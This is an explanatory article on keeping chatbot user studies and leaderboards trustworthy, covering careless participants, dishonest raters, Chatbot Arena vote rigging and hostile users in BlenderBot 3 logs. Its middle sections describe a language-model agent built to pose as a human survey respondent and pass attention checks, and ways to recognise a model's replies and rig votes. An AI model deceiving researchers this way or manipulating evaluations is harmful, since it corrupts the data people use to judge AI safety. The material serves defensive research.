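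A participant who jokes while testing a chatbot may also be a curious user. If someone tells a meal-planning chatbot that they eat only blue food and then gives their age as 140 on the questionnaire, the researchers should discard the questionnaire but keep the transcript.

### Honest people who fail attention checks

An attention check is a question that supposedly only a careless person would get wrong, such as an instruction to choose "strongly disagree". Curran and Hauser (2019) had people talk through such questions aloud and found that they occasionally had valid reasons for a "wrong" answer. This happened much more with some questions than others, and questions written for the purpose generally worked better than improvised ones. For example, a chatbot study might treat agreement with "I have never typed a message" as careless, but someone who dictates everything could truthfully agree.

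How many people fail a check depends heavily on the question. The pollster Morning Consult put several checks into one survey and found failure rates from under 1% to well over 50%. The animal-advocacy research group Faunalytics warns that a check meant to catch workers abroad who rush through surveys for money may also catch people with low reading comprehension. Those people may also be more likely to misread a chatbot's warning about an ingredient. If so, excluding them would hide some of the harm the study was meant to find.

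Attention checks can also miss most careless participants. In *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, Kay (2025) gave participants 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". On Prolific and CloudResearch's Connect, people who agreed with one statement mostly disagreed with its opposite. On MTurk, people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite too, for more than 96% of the pairs. Removing people who failed common checks didn't solve the problem, and neither did recruiting only workers with good records.

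Kay explains that careless people often give the same answer, or nearly the same one, many times in a row rather than answering at random. In the rare-harm example, the 4% who aren't reading could therefore add between zero and four percentage points, depending on whether they settle on "no" or "yes". A questionnaire in which "yes" sometimes means harm and sometimes means safety would at least expose them.

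### How much of the data language models produce

Careful answers are no longer good evidence of a careful person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a synthetic respondent from OpenAI's o4-mini model and about 500 words of instructions. The program had an invented age, income and education, remembered its earlier answers, and typed with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. On a question with instructions for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17.

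Westwood's experiment shows that such a respondent can work, but does not measure how common they are. Models have become much more capable since. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and three colleagues, 2026) points out that completing a survey from a link is easier than keeping up a believable account on a platform that watches for fraud. It also distinguishes an autonomous agent from a person who asks a chatbot for help with an answer. One of the five works for Prolific and another has advised it, but the distinction is sound and explains some of the disagreement over how common the problem is.

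Prolific funded the largest of these counts, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon et al., 2026), which looked for agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka et al., 2026) counted respondents who failed a series of tests designed to tell humans from agents. Two other studies looked for participants who had any help from a language model. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people about privacy in mid-2025 and flagged those who repeatedly pasted in text or admitted using AI. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records from 928 people to find answers that the participant could not have typed.

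| Source | What it counts | MTurk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | Agents | 11–16% | 1% or less |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failed tests for agents | 40% | Prolific 6%, CloudResearch 10% |
| Xu and Malkin | Suspected help from a language model | 84% | Prolific 8% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research* | Answers probably not typed by the participant | Not tested | Prolific about 9% |

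All three comparisons found MTurk far worse than the other platforms, but they disagree about how common AI agents are on those platforms. Part of the disagreement comes from false alarms, since 2.4% of the people Zhang and colleagues tested in person also failed. Correcting for this would lower Prolific's rate from 6% to about 4%, and distracted people at home may fail more often than people in a supervised room. Another possible reason is that Gordon and colleagues recruited only participants with high approval ratings.

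Their detector also needs outside testing, because Prolific built it and has not released it, and Westwood objects that nobody else can check the study's result. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the detector correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. In the study, it flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses in twelve samples, and about 16% of 400 in the thirteenth, from MTurk. The flagged responses were also poor, and more typical of old scripted bots than of current models, which scored better than people on nearly every measure. Agents were therefore probably still rare on the better platforms in early 2026, though Gordon told Retraction Watch that he wouldn't be confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

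### People who pass for bots

Many supposed bots have turned out to be people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a 2026 paper by Leib Litman and colleagues on MTurk workers with a history of bad data. The researchers showed them pictures of objects, such as an eggplant, that have different names in American and Indian English, and 96% gave the Indian name. Video interviews confirmed that they were people, many with little English, who were posing as Americans for the money. The researchers also found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk accounts. Litman co-founded CloudResearch, which competes with MTurk on quality. The studies date from 2018 to 2023, so they can't show how common AI agents are now.

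Litman mainly blames fraud, whereas the psychologist Justin Sulik puts more blame on carelessness, which researchers encourage with long, dull and badly paid surveys. *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers* (Cuskley and Sulik, 2024) re-examines a study in which about 97% of the 529 respondents were dismissed as bots. Of those dismissed, 193 had been ineligible, 136 had failed a quiz about the consent form, and only 16 had failed attention checks. A person in a hurry could fail in any of these ways.

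Researchers' impressions are a weak guide to which explanation is right. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, including 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed at least some language-model use in their data, and some of the others may have missed it. Of the 44, 28 had treated unusually fast completion as a sign. But the suspected users in Xu and Malkin's survey took longer than other participants, with a median of ten minutes against six, although this difference could be due to chance.

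Performance isn't a dependable sign either. The participants flagged by their keystrokes did up to 1.5 standard deviations better than others on some tasks, but in Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of suspected chatbot users passed a reading check, compared with 91% of the others. Since 41 of the 46 suspects came from MTurk, many may have been careless people who used a chatbot only for the written questions. The suspects were also more comfortable than others with drones filming them in private places such as bedrooms. If people like these rated a chatbot, they might report fewer problems than real users would.

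### What the remedies cost honest participants

The easiest remedy is to ask people not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin did this on Prolific, suspected use fell from 4 people out of 50 to none, though the difference could be due to chance. The request takes honest people almost no effort to follow, and it also stopped some agents. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin told three commercial agents to complete the survey. Anthropic's Claude finished the ordinary version in 17 of 30 attempts but refused every time when the survey included a request for human answers. Perplexity's agent fell from 21 completions to 7, and Google's Gemini refused both versions. A fraudster could still use an agent that ignores the request.

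Blocking copy and paste worked badly on MTurk. At least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use a language model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. In a field test, blocking would also interfere with normal use, because people often paste emails, recipes and code into chatbots, and some draft their messages elsewhere because they find typing in a small box difficult.

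Researchers can instead allow pasting and record it. In one pilot reported in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025), 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with a written question. That is far more than the share Xu and Malkin suspected on the same platform, but some may only have been translating the instructions or correcting their grammar. Subtler traces are even harder to interpret. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* concedes that the response-time patterns it had taken as signs of bots in Prolific data could not establish that any bots were present.

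False alarms are as much of a problem here as in counting rare attackers. If 1% of participants are agents, and a test catches all of them but wrongly flags 2.4% of humans, about 70% of those flagged will be human. These errors affect fairness as well as accuracy, because 17 of the 44 researchers who had noticed language-model use rejected the submissions. It is safer to pay everyone, mark the doubtful records and calculate the failure rate with and without them. Recording keystrokes also raises privacy concerns. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* recommends storing only patterns, such as whether someone typed or pasted, and checking any IP-address tracking against EU data-protection law.

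Identity checks make it harder to sell an account or pose as an American. Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, says the company uses "bank-grade ID verification". But a verified person can still hand the task to a chatbot. The checks also exclude people who lack documents or don't want to show them. This could bias a study of hostile use, since someone willing to attack a chatbot anonymously may hesitate after uploading a passport.

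Changing the pay could have prevented the templates in Anthropic's project. Researchers can pay for time, limit the number of attacks per person, or give a bonus for each attack that differs from earlier ones. Each option has a drawback. For example, hourly pay rewards slow work, and a limit stops the most productive testers. Ganguli and colleagues paid their Upwork testers $20 an hour, but 17 people are too few for a useful comparison. Better evidence on money and AI use may come from *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026), a registered trial with about 3,000 Prolific participants that runs until the end of December 2026.

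Supervised sessions, in which a researcher watches by video or in person, are the surest way to confirm that a human is doing the work. They are expensive, and they exclude people without a webcam, a private room or a free hour during the day. They may also make participants more polite, which matters little for an ordinary task such as planning dinner but could spoil a test of hostile use. A sensible compromise is to invite a random tenth of participants to supervised sessions and let the rest work alone. If benign users meet failures at very different rates in the two settings, the researchers should check whether the people who declined the invitation differ from those who accepted. If that doesn't explain the gap, they should suspect the unsupervised data.

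## What a minority of dishonest raters does to the results

Unlike a careless participant, a dishonest rater wants the study to reach a particular result. Someone who wants a chatbot to look safe can rate 98 out of 100 replies honestly and lie only about the two harmful ones. They would pass almost any attention check and agree with honest raters 98% of the time. How much damage dishonest raters can do depends on how many there are and whether they can choose what they rate.

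### Seven kinds of user

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes SafetyMix, a benchmark that simulates dishonest raters. Each simulated user supplies short messages and labels each one safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns from the labels. The messages come from a pool of 30,000 that crowdworkers wrote. About 10% of the messages are unsafe, and half of the pool was meant to be difficult to classify, such as insults that contain no rude words.

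| User | Messages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | Correct |
| Troll | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | 80% reversed |
| Master troll | Difficult, safe and unsafe | 80% reversed |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | 80% random |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and difficult, safe and unsafe | Always "safe" |
| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and difficult, safe and unsafe | Always "unsafe" |
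| Gaslight troll | Difficult, unsafe only | Always "safe" |

A matrix describes each kind of user by giving the chance of each reported label for each true one. This is the matrix for an ordinary troll:

| | Reported safe | Reported unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Truly safe | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Truly unsafe | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A helper's matrix has 1 where the labels match and 0 elsewhere. If half the users are helpers and half are trolls, the average matrix has 0.6 where the labels match and 0.4 elsewhere, so 40% of all labels are wrong.

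The matrix also shows how far off a study would be if it simply counted the labels. If 10% of messages are unsafe, the mixed group would label 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 42%, of them unsafe. With safe trolls instead of ordinary ones, the figure would be 5%. It would also be 5% with gaslight trolls, but the true share of unsafe messages would be 55%, because everything gaslight trolls send is unsafe.

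In each experiment, Ju and colleagues mixed equal numbers of helpers and one kind of troll. Each user supplied about ten messages, and the classifier learned from only 200 labelled messages. The researchers then tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, giving safe and unsafe ones equal weight. The error rate was 4% when all the users were helpers and 31% when half were ordinary trolls.

### Judging the message or the person

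Ju and colleagues tried to remove the bad labels before the final training. To filter by message, they trained a classifier on part of the data, used it to predict the labels in the rest, and discarded every message where the prediction and the user's label disagreed. To filter by user, they discarded all messages from users whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often. A combined filter removed the worst users, then the disputed messages from the remaining users.

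They also tried a softer method that scores each message:

score = α × *f* + (1 − α) × *g*

*f* is the probability the classifier gives to the user's label, *g* is the average of *f* over the same user's other messages, and α sets how much each counts. Suppose a user has labelled ten messages, and the classifier gives one of the labels a 60% chance of being right. It gives 20% to seven of the other labels and 90% to two, so *g* is (7 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.9) ÷ 9, or about 0.36. With α = 0.5, the message scores 0.48. If the cut-off is 0.5, the filter discards the message, although it would have kept it based on *f* alone. If the user's other labels had been eight at 90% and one at 20%, the same message would have scored 0.71 and been kept.

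Several labels from one person give much stronger evidence about whether that person is a troll than one label does. Suppose honest raters disagree with a reliable reference on 10% of items and trolls disagree on 80%. Discarding every label that disagrees with the reference would remove 10% of the honest labels and keep 20% of the trolls' labels. Rejecting anyone who disagrees on at least five items out of ten would remove about 0.2% of honest raters and more than 99% of trolls.

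The table gives the classifier's error rate after each kind of filtering. The last row shows what a perfect filter would achieve.

| Filter | Helpers only | Troll | Master | Lazy | Safe | Unsafe | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 29% | 16% | 21% | 22% | 21% |
| By message | 5% | 19% | 18% | 8% | 20% | 21% | 31% |
| By user | 6% | 23% | 23% | 13% | 20% | 21% | 38% |
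| By user and message | 5% | 12% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 10% | 28% |
| Soft score | 4% | 15% | 14% | 9% | 17% | 21% | 30% |
| Perfect | 4% | 8% | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5% | 5% |

The combined filter did best against most trolls. Filtering only by user was less effective, partly because it also threw away the trolls' correct labels, which matters when there are only 200.

Against ordinary trolls, even the combined filter discarded many good messages. It caught 83% of the bad ones, but 46% of what it discarded was good. A classifier can learn well enough from the remaining messages, but the loss is more likely to distort a study that measures a failure rate, because the filter discards messages on which a person and a classifier disagree. These probably include many of the unusual failures that the study was meant to find.

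### Why filtering backfires against gaslight trolls

With gaslight trolls, most of the filters raised the error rate from 21% to between 28% and 38%. Another method, which blends the users' labels with the classifier's predictions during training, left it at 21%.

Filtering by message caught only 12% of the trolls' messages, and 71% of what it discarded was good. The likely reason is that the filter learns from the data it is supposed to clean. Gaslight trolls supply about 100 of the 200 messages, all of them unsafe and labelled safe. If 10% of the helpers' messages are unsafe, only about ten messages in the whole set are correctly labelled unsafe. The classifier therefore learns to label unsafe text as safe, which matches the trolls' labels and contradicts the helpers' correct ones.

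Ju and colleagues suggest a related cause, that the data contain no difficult unsafe messages with correct labels to contradict the trolls' labels. Neither explanation fully accounts for the error rate of the filter by user, which was the highest of all even though the filter removed 63% of the trolls' messages and no one else's.

Today's language models could probably classify most of these messages without learning from the users, which would remove the circularity. But a filter based on such a model would discard reports of any failure that the model can't detect. The benchmark's trolls were simulated, so it can't show how common each type is. However, knowing a user's other messages also helped to identify bad ones in real conversations with Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot.

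A gaslight troll needs to choose both the text and the label. Researchers can prevent one person from controlling both by having other people, chosen at random, rate each conversation. The participant's own rating is still worth collecting, because only the participant knows whether the reply was useful, but it shouldn't be the only one.

### Rigging votes on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, type a prompt, see replies from two models and vote for the better one. The site hides the models' names until after the vote. It then gives each model a score using the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a model with score *a* beats one with score *b* is 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b*)).

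Voting-based leaderboards keep models anonymous to stop people from voting for a favourite. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that simple features of the text revealed whether a particular model had written a reply, with more than 95% accuracy for most of the models they tested. In an offline simulation, they then added rigged votes to a log of about 1.7 million real ones. The simulated attacker recognised the target model with 95% accuracy and didn't vote when that model seemed to be absent.

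| Change in rank | Rigged votes | As a share of the model's existing votes | Exchanges needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 3.5% | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 6.6% | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 16% | 24,000 |

The number of ratings behind each result is a better guide to a study's resistance to dishonest raters than the total number of ratings. The 696 rigged votes that moved a model into first place were equal to 3.5% of that model's 20,071 votes. They were only 0.04% of all votes, which makes the ranking look more fragile than it was.

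An attacker trying to raise one model's ranking on Chatbot Arena spends most of the effort waiting for that model to appear. Only about 1% of new contests involve any given model, according to *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025). Votes on other contests can also help, because a model rises when its rivals lose. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that Min and colleagues significantly changed the top rankings with a few hundred rigged votes out of 1.7 million.

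Zhao, Rush and Goyal's earlier *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) used a smaller set of 55,000 votes on 64 models and treated the votes as honest. When attackers supplied 10% of the votes, three models rose from 21st to 17th, from 39th to 28th and from 36th to 29th. Zhao and colleagues justify the 10% by noting that the site shows new models more often, which gives an attacker more chances to vote for one. When 10% of votes were random instead, one of the three models rose five places, another fell five and the third didn't move.

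### Defences and later findings

Huang and colleagues put the cost of an attack without defences at about $440, nearly all of it for building the software that recognises the model. With defences, the attacker also has to pay for accounts and for each action:

cost = (*N* ÷ *m*, rounded up) × cost per account + *N* × cost per action + cost of recognising the model

If each account may take *m* actions, an attack that needs *N* actions takes *N*/*m* accounts. If Chatbot Arena allowed 100 exchanges per account, for example, an attack that needs 45,000 exchanges would take 450 accounts. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for suspicious voters, and its developers were adding logins and another test for bots. Some such defences were needed, because in October 2024 Zhao and colleagues got 100 automated votes past the site's bot checks. They made every vote a tie to avoid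 distorting the ranking.

Checks for suspicious voters compare each person's votes with those of ordinary users. Attackers can evade these checks by voting in line with the published ranking whenever the model they are targeting isn't in the comparison. Huang and colleagues therefore tested publishing slightly inaccurate scores, so that anyone copying them would reproduce the errors and be easier to detect. Larger errors improved detection but also gave honest readers a less accurate ranking.

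More recent work confirms that close rankings are easy to upset. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) shows that reversing three carefully chosen votes out of 57,477 changed the top model. A real voter can't reverse other people's votes, but adding nine well-chosen ones had the same effect. Random changes of similar size hardly affected the overall ranking. Putting one model above another by more than the statistical uncertainty took about 13 times as many changes, on average across the paper's datasets. If three votes can decide first place, the two models are effectively tied and should be reported that way.

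*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested manipulation on about 100,000 votes for 55 models. Rigging fewer than 2% of the votes could move many models up two or three places, and rigging 10% could move some up as many as 20. The number of rigged votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. Arena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, so the smaller attack might need about 100,000 rigged votes and the larger one about 500,000.

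Fleisig and colleagues also found a method that requires no dishonest votes. A model's supporters can ask only the kinds of question it answers best and then vote for whichever reply is better. By adding contests in Hungarian, the researchers raised one model from 33rd to 18th. No test of honesty would catch these voters, because they judge each pair of replies honestly. The remedy is to group the prompts by language or subject and fix each group's weight in advance, as a study should also do with benign, curious and adversarial users.

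Another method is to enter extra copies of a model that loses to the favoured model but beats the favoured model's rivals. This raised some models by up to 15 places. Fleisig and colleagues gave more weight to wins by strong models, which reduced the largest gain to eight places but slightly increased the average gain, from 2.74 to 2.81 places.

All these rankings come from offline simulations, so they show what an attacker could achieve, not what anyone has done. Chatbot Arena said in Huang and colleagues' paper that it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate its ranking. According to Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it is listed, and the ranking software is public. Outsiders can therefore check the ranking calculations, but not whether each voter was honest.

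The incentive to cheat has probably grown. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts Arena's valuation at $3.1 billion and describes a new alignment ranking that covers unrequested actions, misattributed statements and false claims to have finished a task.

### How far a small dishonest share can move a rate

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed a simple model of contaminated data. A share 1 − ε of the data comes from the source that researchers want to study, and the remaining share ε can come from anywhere. If honest raters would report a failure rate *f* and dishonest ones report *q*, the measured rate is:

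(1 − ε) × *f* + ε × *q*

If each reply gets one rating and raters can't choose their replies, the error in the measured failure rate is ε × (*q* − *f*), where ε is the share of ratings that are dishonest, *q* is the share of those that report a failure, and *f* is the true failure rate. The error can never be larger than ε. Suppose the true failure rate is 2% and 4% of ratings are dishonest. If the dishonest raters call everything a failure, the measured rate is 5.9%, and if they call everything safe, it is 1.9%. A small dishonest group, like careless participants, can therefore make a rare failure look much more common but can hide very little of it. This limit on hiding failures no longer holds if a reply counts as a failure only when every rater agrees, because one dishonest rater can then hide a failure by calling the reply safe.

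The same formula gives a range for the true rate. If a study measures 5% and its designers are confident that no more than 4% of the ratings are dishonest, the true rate is between about 1% and 5.2%.

Comparisons between similar models are even easier to distort. If honest voters prefer one model 52% of the time, dishonest voters who always choose the other model need to cast only about 4% of all votes to produce a tie.

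Statisticians often limit the effect of extreme values by using the median or discarding those values. If 10% of ratings are dishonest, the median will still fall between the 44th and 56th percentiles of the honest ratings. These methods work well for measuring how helpful the replies were, but they are useless for measuring rare failures. If 2% of replies are harmful, the median reply is harmless, and discarding extreme ratings removes the ones that report harm.

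### When honest raters are the minority

If more than half of the data may be dishonest, no method can be sure of finding the right answer from the data alone, because the dishonest raters could behave exactly like honest ones who believe something else. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) shows that researchers can still often produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. If a share α of the data is honest, the list needs roughly 1/α answers in favourable cases, so it might have about four if a quarter of the data is honest.

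The method works because dishonest data that resemble the honest data can't shift the answer far, and dishonest data that are very different form a separate cluster, which gets its own place on the list. This requires enough information about each rater to see the clusters. A single yes-or-no answer per person wouldn't reveal any, but a hundred ratings per person might.

Researchers can then use a small sample of trusted data to pick the right answer from the list. The number of trusted items needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. However, using the sample only to choose among the candidates can't improve them. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods produced only low-accuracy lists, so the final answers were inaccurate too.

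In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) apply the same idea to raters. Reliable raters should roughly agree about which items are best, so they form one large cluster. The researchers running the study rate a few items themselves and keep the cluster that agrees with them. This step is necessary because dishonest raters could copy the reliable raters' pattern of scores but attach it to the wrong items.

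The researchers don't have to rate more items as the dataset grows. But the guaranteed limit on each rater's workload rises eightfold if the share of reliable raters halves, and sixteenfold if the permitted error halves. The proof also depends on reliable raters making independent mistakes, which they may not do if they share a background or use the same chatbot for help.

Suppose three groups of raters in a user study put a chatbot's failure rate at 1%, 6% and 70%. Checking random replies would quickly rule out 70%, but it would give the designers little evidence about which of the other two groups is right, because those groups agree on nearly every reply. They would learn more by checking the replies that one of those two groups called harmful and the other called safe.

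### Checked answers and honest dissent

Many studies mix in gold-standard items, questions whose answers the researchers already know, and reject raters who get them wrong. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that such items don't suit open-ended tasks with several good answers, and that they may fail when raters collude. Gold-standard items also tend to be clear cases, so a dishonest rater can answer them correctly and lie only about the difficult items.

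Experts can check a random sample of the ratings. Suppose crowdworkers label 10,000 replies and flag 300 as harmful. Experts check 100 of the flagged replies and find that 60 are harmful, which suggests 180 among the 300. They also check 400 of the other 9,700 and find two harmful replies, which suggests about 49 more. The estimated failure rate is 229 out of 10,000, or 2.3%.

This estimate is right on average even if crowdworkers are dishonest, as long as the experts are right, because the crowdworkers' labels only decide which replies the experts check more often. Useful labels make the estimate more precise. Here the standard error is about 0.37 percentage points, compared with 0.67 if the experts had checked 500 replies at random. That gain disappears if the labels are worthless.

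Experts can be wrong too, and some disagreements have no correct answer. Zhao and colleagues had four committed computer science students compare replies to open-ended questions, with clear instructions and unlimited time. The students' agreement never rose above 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A filter that removed raters for disagreeing with each other could easily have removed all four.

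Filtering out raters who disagree with the majority is most dangerous when a minority notices something that the majority misses. In the STAR experiment, annotators from the targeted group reported hate speech more often than other annotators did. If most raters in a study are from outside the targeted group, the filter will tend to remove the people who can best recognise the harm. It will also lower the measured failure rate, so the company will have little reason to question it.

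Honest dissent usually depends on what the replies say, while dishonest ratings are more likely to serve somebody's interests. A rater who objects to jokes about a particular group should object to them from any model, and should rate the same reply in much the same way if it comes up again. Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for voters whose choices always improve one model's position, since honest votes should sometimes help it and sometimes hurt it. This test is fairer than comparing raters with the majority, although a careful cheat can pass it by rigging only some votes.

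Researchers should hide which model wrote each reply, repeat a few items, and ask for a short reason when a rating is unusual. Before removing anyone, they should check whether their filter for dishonest raters rejects some groups more often than others. If it does, experts, including some from those groups, should read the disputed replies.

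## What logs of deployed chatbots show about hostile users

To weight a study's results for a real product, a company needs to know how many of its users are hostile and how much worse the system behaves towards them. Chatbot logs are the obvious source, but they record what people typed and not why, so every estimate of hostile use depends on a rule for recognising hostility in text.

### Who talked to BlenderBot 3

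In August 2022, Meta put BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot for open-ended conversation, on a public website for adults in the United States. The model is long out of date, but Meta published many of its conversations with ratings of both the user and the bot, which companies rarely do. According to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users had to agree not to provoke the bot into making offensive statements.

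Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations that users had agreed to share between 5 August and 17 November 2022. They called a conversation adversarial if the deployed safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard otherwise. By this rule, 60,128 conversations (26%) were adversarial. The label covers many curious users who were testing the bot's limits, as well as people who were abusing it.

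Paid raters then judged about 13,000 messages from the two sides, with three raters for each message and a majority vote.

| | Standard | Adversarial | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 167,509 | 60,128 | 227,637 |
| Bot messages | 1,962,639 | 799,604 | 2,762,243 |
| User messages that raters found inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% | 10.3% |
| Bot messages that raters found inappropriate | 0.59% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
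| Bot messages that users flagged as inappropriate | 0.099% | 0.104% | 0.101% |

The users were about nine times as likely as the bot to write something inappropriate. Ju and colleagues got a similar result when they used part of the same deployment to test their troll filters, with raters finding about 13% of user messages rude or inappropriate.

Adversarial conversations contained 28.95% of the bot's messages but produced about 62% of its inappropriate replies. The bot's failure rate was 2.4% in these conversations and 0.59% in standard ones, which contained the other 71.05% of its messages. Its overall failure rate was therefore 0.7105 × 0.59% + 0.2895 × 2.4%, or 1.11%. The weights are shares of messages, not conversations, because the failure rate is per message and adversarial conversations were slightly longer.

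If only 5% of the bot's messages had been in adversarial conversations, the overall failure rate would have been 0.95 × 0.59% + 0.05 × 2.4%, or about 0.68%. That is almost two-fifths lower than the actual rate, with no change to the bot.

Meta saw a similar shift in the opposite direction. Before the launch, it recruited some users through a small advertising campaign. Xu and colleagues report that these people held far fewer adversarial conversations, triggered the safety classifier less and talked much less about divisive politics or Meta itself than the users who later arrived through news stories and social media posts. A study limited to the people who answered the advertisements would have underestimated the hostility toward the bot in its first months.

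The 0.68% figure is right only if each group's failure rate stays the same when the group's size changes, and it may not. Many of the adversarial conversations after the launch probably came from people who wanted to see what the new bot would say about Mark Zuckerberg. If they lost interest and only the most persistent attackers stayed, the failure rate in adversarial conversations could rise. If it doubled from the measured rate to 4.8%, the overall failure rate would be 0.80%.

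The measured rates are also less certain than they might seem from the size of the logs, because only about 6,200 of the rated messages came from the bot. If these were split between the groups in the same proportions as the full data, the 2.4% rate for adversarial conversations comes from about 43 inappropriate replies, and the 0.59% rate for the others comes from about 26. On that assumption, the bot was about four times as likely to be inappropriate in an adversarial conversation, with a range of 2.5 to 6.6 times.

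### The offensive replies that nobody reported

Users could give any reply a thumbs down and choose a reason. Hostile and friendly users each flagged about one reply in a thousand as inappropriate, although the raters found a fourfold difference between the groups. A company that relied on user reports would have concluded that the bot treated both groups equally well.

It would also have underestimated the problem. A few days after the launch, Meta AI announced that users had flagged 0.11% of replies as inappropriate, based on feedback from a quarter of participants. The raters' figure for the longer period was ten times as high.

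Many of the flags were also wrong. Raters approved of 44% of the replies that users flagged as inappropriate in standard conversations and 50% in adversarial ones. Allowing for these mistaken flags, users flagged at most about 9% of the inappropriate replies in standard conversations and 2% in adversarial ones.

Hostile users have little reason to report an insult they were trying to provoke, but friendly users rarely reported problems either. Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023), in *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, watched 40 recruited people use a version of the same chatbot and then interviewed them. Giving feedback interrupted the conversation, and one participant said they wouldn't evaluate the bot until at least the end of the chat. A study could therefore ask about problems after the chat ends.

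The hostile users gave little feedback, but most of it was not malicious. In adversarial conversations, raters approved of 81% of the replies users had liked, compared with 77% of those without feedback and 36% of those users had called off topic. People who were rude to the bot still tended to prefer its better replies, so a study shouldn't discard someone's ratings just because they attacked the model.

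### Moving the 5% threshold

Xu and colleagues call their 5% threshold "relatively arbitrary" and repeated the analysis with thresholds of 2% and 1%. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the earlier reweighting to each definition.

| Flagged messages needed | Share of conversations called adversarial | Inappropriate replies, standard | Inappropriate replies, adversarial | Total if 5% of bot messages were in adversarial conversations |
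|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5% | 26% | 0.59% | 2.4% | 0.68% |
| More than 2% | 42% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 0.38% |
| More than 1% | 47% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 0.38% |

The bot behaved worse in adversarial conversations at every threshold, not only at 5%. But the share of adversarial use nearly doubles from the strictest definition to the loosest. The reweighted total falls by almost half, because a lower threshold moves borderline conversations, and their failures, out of the standard group. A company therefore can't combine the adversarial share from one study with failure rates from another unless both define adversarial use the same way.

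A percentage threshold also treats short and long conversations differently. One flagged message is enough to label a conversation of up to 19 messages as adversarial, but a conversation of 20 to 39 messages needs two. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, about 17% of harmless 19-message conversations would be labeled adversarial.

The deployed classifier made many mistakes. On labelled messages from this deployment, it scored 51 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, while a version retrained on the deployment's own data scored 98. Part of this gap arose because the original classifier had already blocked the unsafe replies it recognised, leaving only the ones it missed in the log. Anyone who repeats the analysis may get different groups, because the labels in the files that Xu and colleagues released come from another classifier.

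Xu and colleagues don't specify whether the bot's own messages counted towards the 5% threshold. If they did, the comparison is partly circular. Suppose a chatbot's users are all polite, each conversation has nine messages from the user and nine from the bot, and 1% of the bot's messages are offensive at random. If the classifier catches them all, a single offensive reply puts a conversation over 5%. About 8.6% of these polite users' conversations would then count as adversarial, and 11.6% of the bot's messages in them would be offensive, compared with none in the rest.

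The BlenderBot result can't be entirely circular. Raters, who did not use the classifier, found inappropriate user messages almost five times as often in the adversarial group. BlenderBot also replaced replies that the classifier flagged as unsafe with a stock change of subject, so most of the offensive replies that reached users were ones the classifier had not flagged. But if the log counted the blocked replies as flagged messages, a polite user could still have been placed in the adversarial group because the bot kept producing such replies.

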